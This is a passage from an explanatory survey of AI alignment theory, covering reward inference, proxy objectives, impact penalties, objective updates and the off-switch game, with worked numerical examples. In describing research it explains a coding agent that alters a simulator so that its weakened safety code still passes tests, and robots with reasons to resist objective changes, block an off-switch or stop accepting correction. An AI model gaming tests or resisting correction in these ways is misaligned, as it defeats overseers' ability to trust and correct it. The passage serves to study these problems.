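|---|---|---|
| An intact vase | She takes the best action for her goal | Walks round it |
| A broken vase | She takes the worst action for her goal | Walks round it |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Walks round it |

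All three explanations predict Alice's behaviour perfectly in every room. Asking her what she wants cannot show which one is right, because her answer is also behaviour. If she wanted the vase broken and always did the opposite of what would serve her goals, she would tell the robot to protect it.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The second explanation reverses only the wants and the planner of the first, so the two are about equally simple. The explanation from habit is probably simpler than the true one, although this is a conjecture, because a true account of a person has to include many particular errors. For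 example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The other results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

Whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The researchers hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would let a system infer the rest from enough data. For example, hardly anyone would believe that Alice does the opposite of what she wants every time she crosses a room, and a system that rules this out has eliminated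 the second explanation.

It is less clear how accurate the assumptions need to be. Researchers commonly assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips, as Shah and colleagues did when their robot inferred Alice's wishes from the state of a room. But many human errors are systematic, and a system that assumes random slips may mistake a repeated error for a preference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will be free of such faults, and asks whether the inferred reward will still be close to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far people's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. Modest assumptions may therefore be enough, but because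 they will always be slightly wrong, this depends largely on how much harm a slight error can do.

### When a small error is enough

Mistaking a means for an end can be very harmful in some environments. Marklund and colleagues constructed an environment where an agent can reach a valuable goal only occasionally, and only by passing through an intermediate state where it loses one point. A system that learns from people's choices may treat this state as good in itself, because people choose it on the way to the goal. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is even a twentieth of the goal's value, and the goal is valuable and hard enough to reach, the agent maximises the learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. The researchers expect the problem to arise in more realistic environments but have not proved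 a general theorem.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves more general results about proxies, which are objectives that approximate what people value. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which have four possible settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rate the best setting 0.9, two slower ones 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that causes a crash 0. If the agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1, it will cause the crash. With ten switches, the agent could agree with people about 1,023 of the 1,024 settings and still prefer the worst, as long as people rate no setting 1.

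The requirement is less strict when people are easier to please. If they considered 100 of the 1,024 settings perfect, an agent would be certain to choose the worst only if it were wrong about at least 101 settings, undervaluing all 100 perfect ones and overvaluing the worst.

The main theorem concerns a world that varies continuously, like the positions of objects in a room. Suppose the designer tests a proxy on randomly chosen states and accepts it if

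P(|proxy value − human value| > α) < β

Here α is the largest error the designer will tolerate, and β limits how often larger errors may occur. However small α and β are, some proxy passes the test but is catastrophic. As an agent gets better at maximizing this proxy, the expected human value falls towards its minimum. To build one, Cross and colleagues roughly copy the human values and add a very narrow spike of high value at the state people like least. Random tests almost never land on the spike, but an agent looking for the highest proxy value will eventually find it.

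Cross and colleagues call this proxy "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Forgetting about vases is a much more ordinary mistake for a designer to make than adding a spike at the worst state in the world. The theorem proves that dangerous proxies exist, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one. Estimating that would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

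Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already studied proxies that omit something people value, so Cross and colleagues also modeled agents that value all the same things as people but weigh them differently. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but give too much weight to the number of meals. It may then buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Designers could easily make this mistake even if they listed everything that matters.

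In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to provide to make a very capable agent safe if its objective depends only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns rewards for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can correct any one loophole once they know about it, but there are too many to find in advance. An incompetent agent would be less dangerous because it could not get such changes into the code.

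Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the designer's objective must contain:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. D increases as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify a safe outcome, which takes information, and provide alternatives in case that outcome is unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million alternatives. The researchers suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, so describing millions or billions would be impractical.

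How impractical this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the designer requires an average score of 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary reward would score about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. The minimum reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. That is plausible if an outcome means a complete record of everything that happens, since almost all possible records are gibberish.

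But the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human instructions do not work this way. "Don't hurt anyone," for example, excludes a vast number of outcomes at once. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed may still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave for future work the other ways of generalizing from one outcome to another, which people rely on when they give instructions.

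### Whether the safeguard has to be an impact penalty

Even with these qualifications, a system will sometimes act on an incomplete or mistaken idea of what its designer wants, so intent communication needs a supplement. That supplement need not be an impact penalty. Employers do not handle gaps in a contract by docking workers' pay for everything they change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe several other arrangements, such as renegotiating the contract or agreeing in advance who will decide any question it leaves open.

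Employers can also deliberately weaken a reward. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers may neglect things that tests don't measure well, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might weaken the reward for speed so that the car does not neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to reward.

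The 2026 results support limiting how hard a system pursues its objective, which is different from limiting how much it changes the world. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, systems that choose at random from a top share of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one action in a million leads to the spike, where the proxy is highest and human value is lowest. A maximizer will take that action, but a quantilizer that chooses evenly from the top 10% will take it only once in 100,000 choices on average.

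Marklund and colleagues prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. However little information the designer can convey, some objective leads to better results than uninformed behaviour when combined with enough restraint. This holds as long as some forms of uninformed behaviour are better than others. The restraint is a penalty on departing from a default way of behaving. An impact penalty is similar, but it compares states of the world rather than ways of behaving. Developers of language models often use such a restraint during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its earlier version. However, a restrained system may also be less useful.

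Neither result specifically supports impact penalties. The information theorem applies only when the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings. It doesn't cover agents that keep asking questions and receiving feedback, which Marklund and colleagues recommend studying. It also doesn't seem to cover penalties with an inaction baseline, because the agent must know its surroundings to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing. The theorem about spikes can apply to an objective that includes a penalty. For example, a reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting state is still a fixed score for each state of the world, so passing a test of accuracy would not guarantee that maximizing it is safe. Impact penalties are also incomplete, since choosing a baseline and weight involves guesses about what matters.

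The alternatives also have weaknesses. Even if the system asks a question, nobody may be available to answer. Pausing is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, so it would suit the robot with the box but not a rescuer in a fire. A narrower task, such as carrying boxes only through empty rooms, avoids many unforeseen cases but gives up the benefits of the wider one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a robot's willingness to ask could show that it shares its designer's goals, since a misaligned robot loses more by being corrected. But they point out that a misaligned robot could ask many questions about matters where it has nothing to lose and stay silent about the rest.

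A safeguard can also fail because it is part of the objective. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button for its owner to press if something goes wrong, and the pump strongly avoids any outcome in which he presses it. After the explosion he reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him first. This outcome satisfies the pump's objective because nobody presses the button. An impact penalty can fail in the same way if a system keeps the measured change small in a way its designer did not foresee. Having a person who can stop the system from outside avoids this problem, but only if the system has no reason to interfere and the person notices the danger in time.

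## A mathematical model that compares the two strategies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which a designer can both stop a robot from outside and redirect it. In one version, the robot must also leave alone everything its objective omits. The model can therefore be used to compare a perfect impact penalty, regular communication of intent, and a combination of the two.

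### A world with limited resources

The model represents the state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that the designer cares about. The designer's utility, U(s), increases with each attribute. A second function, C(s), measures resource use. It also increases with each attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Once the resources are used up, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

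The designer can change the world only through the robot, whose objective mentions J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this limit rather than derive it, and the reasons they give for it are much the same as those that make contracts incomplete. The robot changes the world gradually and maximises its objective in the long run. They assume nothing else about how it does so, so the results for a fixed objective hold for any method of optimisation.

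Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen:

U(s) = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

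C(s) = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² − 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually led to a loss.

The following illustration uses the same two functions with invented starting values. Revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity at 4 and well-being at 8, so utility is 16. The squares add up to 88, which leaves 12 units of resources unused. No attribute can fall below 0. (Below 0 the squares would start to grow again, and C would no longer rise with every attribute.)

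### What a fixed objective leads to

Suppose the robot maximises the sum of revenue and engagement. It can spend the 12 unused units without harming anything. After that, it can gain only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, which it does until both reach 0. Revenue and engagement then each equal √50, or about 7.07. Utility is 14.14, so the designers are worse off than at the start.

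Theorem 1 states the general pattern. Take any continuous objective that rises with each of the J attributes it mentions. If the world settles in some state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k

If well-being were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue, so the world would not yet have settled. This holds only if every attribute uses resources. A picture hanging on a wall, out of everyone's way, uses hardly any, so a robot would gain almost nothing by removing it.

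An omitted attribute can sometimes end at its floor without harm. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the model, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, in which utility is x + 2y and x + y can be at most 5. A robot that maximises y alone also maximises utility, because a unit of resources always adds more utility when spent on y.

Theorem 2 identifies the worlds in which a fixed, incomplete objective can do unlimited damage. The condition is that for every number u, the set

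{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Neth's example fails the condition, because one can keep exchanging x for y forever and keep gaining. If the condition holds, then for every u, every objective of the kind in Theorem 1 and every attribute k that the objective omits, there is a number B such that

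if bₖ < B, utility in the long run is at most u

Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete objective can be optimized to its limit without utility staying below some fixed level.

The proof of the main direction starts from the state that scores highest on the robot's objective among those with utility of at least u. Such a state exists by compactness. From there, the robot could raise its score by lowering attribute k slightly further and increasing an attribute that the objective includes. The new state must have utility below u, because it scores higher than every state with utility of at least u. A robot that increases its objective as far as possible therefore eventually reaches a state with utility below u, provided the lower bound on k is low enough to allow the last exchange.

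Diminishing returns make the condition plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that the set is compact if every attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and approaches zero. The proof also requires that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that each unit of increase in an attribute always uses more than some minimum amount of resources. On the platform, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.125 for diversity and 0.0625 for well-being, so a unit of resources adds four times as much utility when spent on revenue as on well-being.

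Neth objects that Theorem 2 does not show that a fixed objective makes things worse in any particular world, because it covers only floors that are low enough. In another of his examples, utility is x + y, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and the robot maximises x. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each and a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. If y could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7. His objection also applies to the platform, where utility never ends below 14.14. Designers who started with 2 of everything, for a utility of 8, would be much better off with the fixed objective than with no robot.

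Neth also finds the condition too strict, since it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. A badly chosen objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He prefers a condition based on the idea that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best attainable states. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a fixed objective misses the best outcome, though the designer may still end up better off than before. The platform's best outcome is 5 of everything, for a utility of 20, and the fixed objective misses it from any starting point.

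Neither version specifies how soon the loss arrives. Some evidence suggests that the rise and fall also happens outside such simple worlds. Neth cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found similar curves when they used reinforcement learning with a simplified model of the reward.

### Holding the omitted attributes still

The first remedy is an idealised impact penalty. The robot may do whatever it likes with the attributes in its objective, but every other attribute has to keep its starting value. The designer also gives the robot the correct trade-offs between the mentioned attributes, by using the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed:

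objective(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K at the start)

Here s_J stands for the mentioned attributes and s_K for the omitted ones. By Proposition 2, the objective then equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the designer. The proposition follows from the definition because the omitted attributes never change.

On the platform, diversity stays at 4 and well-being at 8, which uses 80 of the 100 units. The robot divides the other 20 equally between revenue and engagement, so each becomes √10, or 3.16, and utility rises to 3.16 + 3.16 + 4 + 8 = 18.32. If the objective mentioned revenue and well-being instead, utility would reach 18.65, the highest value for any pair of attributes.

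The freeze prevents the disaster but falls short of 20, because it also prevents changes that the designers want. Well-being is so high relative to the other attributes that the designers would give up some of it for more of the others. Even a perfect penalty, which affects only things that people value, is too restrictive in this case.

### Updating the objective

The second remedy lets the omitted attributes change but has the designer check the result. At intervals of length δ, the designer looks at the state of the world and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

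Proposition 3 shows that this does not help if the robot can behave as badly as its objective allows. For example, the robot might raise revenue, its objective, from 2 to 2.01 while letting well-being fall from 8 to 0, which would lower utility by 7.99. However short the interval between checks, the robot could do enough damage before the next one to outweigh its gains. The designer therefore cannot guarantee a better result than switching the robot off immediately, which leaves utility unchanged.

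Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this result unsatisfying and add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it does not waste resources. An efficient robot may still reduce well-being, but only to raise something in its objective. Formally, it never moves to a state if another possible state scores at least as well on the objective, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one attribute by less.

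By Theorem 3, the designer should put the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities in the objective. If their sensitivities are strictly higher than all the others, there is a region around the current state in which every efficient move that raises the objective also raises utility. The robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The guarantee covers only a limited region because sensitivities change as the attributes change.

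Proposition 4 links these regions together. If the robot moves at a speed below ε, it travels less than ε × δ between two updates. Utility keeps rising if that distance always keeps the robot inside the current region. In Imbue's podcast episode *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained that with fast enough updates, an objective only has to provide "local directions of improvement", rather than define what people want in the long run.

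On the platform, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities at first, so the designers put these two in the objective. An efficient robot starts with the unused resources, which raises utility to 18.32, as the freeze did. Revenue and engagement now each have a sensitivity of 1/(2 × 3.16), or 0.158, compared with 0.125 for diversity and 0.0625 for well-being. Moving resources to them from either omitted attribute would raise utility, and moving them from well-being would raise it more, but the objective doesn't specify which attribute to take from.

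Suppose the robot lowers diversity and raises revenue and engagement equally. With well-being still at 8, the squares of the other three attributes add up to 36, so the three become equal at √12, or about 3.46. Utility is then 3 × 3.46 + 8 = 18.39. The three most sensitive attributes are now equally sensitive, but the objective can include only two of them. Lowering the omitted attribute further would reduce utility, so Theorem 3 no longer guarantees an improvement. A robot that always lowered the omitted attribute could not raise utility any further, whichever two the designers chose.

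With luck, the robot might have taken from well-being instead. Revenue and engagement would then have risen to 4, equal to diversity, and well-being would have fallen to √52, or 7.21. Utility would have been 19.21 when the guarantee no longer held, compared with 18.65 for the best freeze. Updates alone may therefore do better or worse than the best freeze, depending on a choice that the designers do not control.

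### Doing both

In the third remedy, the designer updates the objective regularly, and the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant until the next update. The designer now puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute into the objective. This pair would be unsafe if the omitted attributes could change, because a robot told to maximise revenue and well-being could take resources from engagement and diversity. Since the robot must keep those two constant, it can only trade revenue and well-being against each other, so the designer can now tell it to spend less on well-being.

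The table follows the platform through five updates, assuming the robot finishes each exchange before the next update. Ties go to the attribute that comes first.

| Attributes in the objective | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | 6.32 | 2 | 4 | 6.32 | 18.65 |
| Engagement and revenue | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4 | 6.32 | 19.71 |
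| Diversity and well-being | 4.69 | 4.69 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 19.96 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 4.69 | 5 | 5.29 | 19.98 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In the first exchange, engagement and diversity use 4 + 16 = 20 units. The other 80 are split equally between revenue and well-being, so each becomes √40, or 6.32. In each later exchange, the robot adds the squares of the two attributes and divides the total equally between them. For example, the squares of engagement and revenue add up to 4 + 40 = 44, so each becomes √22, or 4.69. No possible state has a utility above 20, because four numbers whose squares add up to 100 have the largest sum when each is 5.

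The combination always ends this way (Proposition 5), and it is the only one of the three remedies guaranteed to reach the optimum. Utility never falls from one update to the next and cannot exceed its maximum, so it must converge. When it does, all sensitivities must be equal and all resources in use, since otherwise some pair of attributes would still allow a gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U is concave and C is convex, which rules out increasing returns. Under that assumption, a state that is the best among nearby states is also the best overall. Without it, the process might stop at a state that is the best only among those nearby.

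The combination amounts to a penalty whose baseline the designer resets at every update. Krakovna had considered a similar reset after each completed task. In the model, the designer inspects the whole world at each reset and can direct the robot to repair anything that has gone wrong.

### How much the assumptions matter

The model's freeze covers exactly the attributes that people value and the objective omits, but nobody has a list of these. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that making a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult and will probably remain so. The platform example shows what happens if the freeze covers too few or too many attributes while the objective is still revenue plus engagement.

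| What the robot has to hold still | Final utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.14 |
| Well-being only | 16.49 |
| Diversity only | 16.96 |
| Diversity and well-being | 18.32 |
| All four attributes | 16 |

Freezing only one of the two omitted attributes loses most of the benefit, and freezing every attribute keeps the platform in its starting state. A real penalty is likely to miss some attributes that matter and freeze others that should change. To hold well-being constant, the robot must also be able to predict how its actions affect well-being, which is outside the objective because it is so hard to measure.

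Measurement is also a problem for updates. In the model, the designer can see the entire history of the world and compare the sensitivities of all its attributes. In practice, a designer who cannot measure well-being may not notice that it is falling. However, the designer does not have to write down the whole utility function. To choose the attributes, the designer only needs to know which ones currently matter most per unit of resources, and people may be able to judge this roughly without exact measurements. They still have to state the correct trade-offs between the few attributes they mention.

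These trade-offs can also go badly wrong, as in the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues, who took up a suggestion of Neth's. Their theorem concerns the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people value at least one of these states at η or less, there is an objective that rises with every attribute and still leads a powerful optimiser to an outcome worth no more than η. On the platform, one such state has revenue at 10 and everything else at 0. An objective that includes all four attributes but gives far too much weight to revenue could bring utility down to about 10, below the 14.14 from an objective that omits two of them. Like their theorem about spikes, this one does not establish how likely such objectives are.

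A freeze limits the damage from wrong weights. If diversity and well-being are held fixed, the worst a bad weighting of revenue and engagement can do is put all 20 remaining units into one of them. Utility would then be √20 + 12, or 16.47, which is slightly above the starting value, partly because the platform began with unused resources. With a budget of 88 units instead of 100, the same mistake would leave utility at 14.83, below the starting value.

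The guarantee also depends on the product of the robot's speed and the interval between updates, so a robot that works ten times as fast needs updates ten times as often. If the designers are busy when the platform's utility reaches 18.39, and the robot keeps taking from diversity until none is left, utility drops to 16.49 before anyone intervenes. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning and then deploy them with frozen parameters. If the only way to change what such a system pursues is to train a new version, the interval between updates could be very long, although users can often correct a system by giving it new instructions.

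The efficiency assumption brings part of an impact penalty into the second remedy by adding a weak rule against unnecessary change. An efficient robot changes only what its objective requires, with change measured as distance from the state at the last update. Proposition 3 shows that without this assumption, frequent communication guarantees nothing. Theorem 3 therefore does not show that updates are enough without such a rule.

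Finally, the robot in the model accepts every new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that designers would have to make sure the robot does not hinder their ability to change the objective, but the model contains nothing to ensure this. A robot that planned ahead for its first objective would have a reason to resist a change, because revenue and engagement would add up to 14.14 if the designers never intervened but add up to only 10 at the designers' optimum. This conflict does not arise in the model because the robot pursues its current objective and does nothing to influence the next one.

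Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hoped to extend the model to designers who are unsure of their own preferences, make mistakes in reasoning, or have to represent many people who disagree. Neth observes that the model also leaves out uncertainty about what the robot's actions will do. Marklund and colleagues' information theorem does not cover continual updating. They think continual updating might reduce risk without limiting what an AI system can do, but they have not proved that it would prevent a catastrophe.

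## Impact penalties as a rule for acting before intent is known

Designers who plan to communicate more of their intent later still need a rule for what the system should do in the meantime. In 2022, Turner and colleagues proposed impact penalties as this rule. They argued that a robot should avoid breaking a vase because its designer may turn out to care about it, and learning this is of little use once the vase is broken. The penalty would support intent communication by preserving the system's ability to follow later instructions.

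### A game in which the objective arrives late

Turner and colleagues start from the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine has a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each, and it must maximise the person's expected reward under those probabilities.

In their version, which they call a delayed specification game, the person at each step either does nothing or gives the machine the complete reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The timing is random and does not depend on what the machine does. Until it receives the function, the machine cannot learn any more about the objective. Turner and colleagues compare the machine to a driver who has no passenger yet and waits where many likely passengers are close by.

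Once the robot knows the true objective, it does whatever is best for that objective. Before then, it needs a measure of how well placed it is to pursue whichever objective it receives. Turner and colleagues use a quantity called POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over possible reward functions R of (V\*(s, R) − R(s))

Here V\*(s, R) is the most reward the robot could expect to collect from state s if it knew that R was the true objective. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the current state, because the robot can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average per step.

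By Theorem 2.7, the value of any way of behaving is the expected reward it earns before the objective arrives, plus the robot's POWER at the moment of arrival, discounted for the delay. The problem becomes simpler if the objective has the same chance p of arriving at every step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption for a designer who knows only the average wait, because it adds the least further information. A designer who expects to wait ten steps would set p to 1/10. By Theorem 2.9, the robot then behaves optimally if it maximises

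R′(s) = (1 − p) × expected reward in s + p × expected value achievable from s once the objective is known

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Planning with a hidden objective is generally very hard to compute, but standard methods can solve this version efficiently.

### How soon the designer will speak

Suppose a shortcut through the vase is worth 8 points now and leaves the robot able to earn 5 later, once it knows the objective. A careful route is worth 6 now and 9 later. These figures are invented, and each is an average over the objectives the designer might have.

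Shortcut: 8(1 − p) + 5p = 8 − 3p

Careful route: 6(1 − p) + 9p = 6 + 3p

The careful route is better when p exceeds 1/3. The shortcut scores 7.7 against the careful route's 6.3 when p is 0.1, and 6.5 against 7.5 when p is 0.5.

This comparison covers a single step, but a broken vase stays broken for as long as the robot waits. If the robot has nothing else to do after crossing the room and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the careful route is better whenever p exceeds about 0.08, which corresponds to an average wait of less than 13 steps.

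Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution in the form of an impact penalty:

expected reward in s − (p / (1 − p)) × (value achievable had the robot done nothing − value achievable from s)

The penalty weight λ is now p/(1 − p), the odds that the objective arrives at the next step. In the one-step example, a p of 1/3 gives a λ of 1/2. The shortcut loses 4 points of achievable value, so its penalty is 2 points, which cancels the 2 extra points it earns. Turner had earlier interpreted λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. In the game, λ depends on how soon the designer expects to correct the reward, so a designer who seriously doubts the reward but expects never to correct it would set λ to zero.

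The formula does not settle older disputes about how to build a penalty. Its baseline, the value achievable after doing nothing, is the same whatever the robot chooses, so it has no effect on the robot's behaviour. The formula also gives the robot credit for gains in its ability to achieve things, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises these gains and relative reachability ignores them. Turner and colleagues have not derived any existing penalty as an exact solution of the game, and they call the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains "more of an art than a science".

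They also admit that the list of possible objectives is hard to specify, and they see existing penalties as rules that work reasonably well whatever the list contains. On this reading, AUP's random auxiliary goals stand in for the objectives the designer might turn out to have.

### Two grid worlds with a late correction

Turner and colleagues returned to two of their earlier grid worlds, one with a crate and one with a person in the way, to check whether the game captures what people mean by avoiding side effects. They compared an ordinary agent that maximised the visible reward with an agent that had an AUP penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals.

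Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true objective. Its score was the reward it had earned by then under that objective, plus the most it could still earn. The table gives the AUP agent's lead over the ordinary agent.

| True objective | Crate world | World with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random objectives: average lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
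| 1,000 random objectives: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The large leads probably reflect the discount factor of 0.996, at which losing 2 points at every step forever adds up to 500. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. The careful agent lost little by waiting, because it could still push the crate into the corner if the designer turned out to want it there, while the ordinary agent could not get the crate back out if the designer wanted it elsewhere.

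The random objectives provide weaker evidence. The researchers drew them from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary goals, which should have favoured AUP, but in the world with a person AUP did better only about half the time. The researchers were unsure why. They also removed the absolute-value bars from AUP's penalty so that gains and losses could cancel out. The agents behaved exactly as before, so these worlds cannot show how a penalty should treat gains.

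### If the objective never arrives

As the average wait grows without limit, the robot does best by maximising its expected reward. In the example, p is then zero and the robot takes the shortcut because it earns 8 points instead of 6, no matter how many possible objectives breaking the vase would ruin. Options are valuable in this model only because somebody may later say which of them to use.

One defence of impact penalties is that they keep the robot's options open for later instructions. This defence is weaker if designers can never convey more of their intent, because no such instructions will come. It works better if communication is incomplete now but will continue, as in the combined remedy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the robot keeps the omitted attributes unchanged between updates.

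Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same point about uncertainty in general in *If We Succeed* (2022). He grants that a machine can average out any uncertainty about its objective that it will never resolve, and so be left with one definite objective. But the averaging is invalid if more evidence can arrive.

Even so, a robot can have reasons to be careful when nobody will ever correct it. It may already believe that most people dislike broken vases, so its expected reward for the shortcut is below 8 from the start. It may also plan for the worst of the rewards that fit the evidence instead of their average, which is why the robot in inverse reward design went round the lava. Turner and colleagues' result assumes a robot that maximises the average, and many people would not want a machine to risk their belongings that way.

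Another optimistic assumption in the game is that the designer conveys a complete and correct objective in a single step. The arguments about incomplete intent give good reason to doubt this. A partial message would presumably still make some of the preserved options useful, but Turner and colleagues do not analyse that case.

The objective also cannot change in response to what the robot does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, and proves that learning to assist has fundamental limits without that restriction. Real preferences do respond to events, and Russell worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. A robot that kept the vase whole until its designer expressed a view might still influence that view.

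### Russell's argument from uncertainty

Russell also makes the stronger claim that a robot in an assistance game will generally help people in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing things whose value it does not know. If so, designers might not need a separate penalty, since the robot's uncertainty about what things are worth to people would already make it cautious. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) had listed minimally invasive algorithms among the things researchers still had to develop.

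The slides of a talk by Russell (2019) give the same reason for caution as defenders of penalties do, which is that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. For this claim, Russell cites Shah and colleagues, whose robot used the state of a room to infer what a person, Alice, wanted. The caution therefore comes from that belief, and uncertainty alone does not produce it. A robot that considers a change as likely to be good as bad will make it for any small advantage, unless it can expect to learn more first. Shah and colleagues' robot broke a vase that stood far from Alice's usual route, because it had no evidence that she cared about it.

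Uncertainty about what a person wants is more useful when that person is there to decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait while a person approves the plan or switches the robot off. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off-switch alone.

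The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to ignore them when e is above 0.4. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot's uncertainty also has to be finely balanced. A robot that is too sure of what an error-prone person wants has less reason to accept being switched off, but too much uncertainty makes it defer so often that it is not much use.

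The best-known reply to Russell's group is the "fully updated deference" argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. If a robot defers to people in order to learn, it has no reason to let them overrule it once it has learned all it can from watching them, even if it is still uncertain about some things. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Being unsure about the colour doesn't make the AI doubt that it should make paperclips. Even a participant in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* who talks about safety in terms of uncertain objectives accepts that the uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn.

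This is a serious problem only if the robot has learned the wrong objective, since a robot with the right one doesn't need correcting. If its original list of possible objectives left out the true one, or if it misread people's mistakes as preferences, it will become confident in the wrong one and stop accepting correction. Uncertainty about the objective is therefore a good reason for caution early on, but it does little to protect against a faulty learning process.

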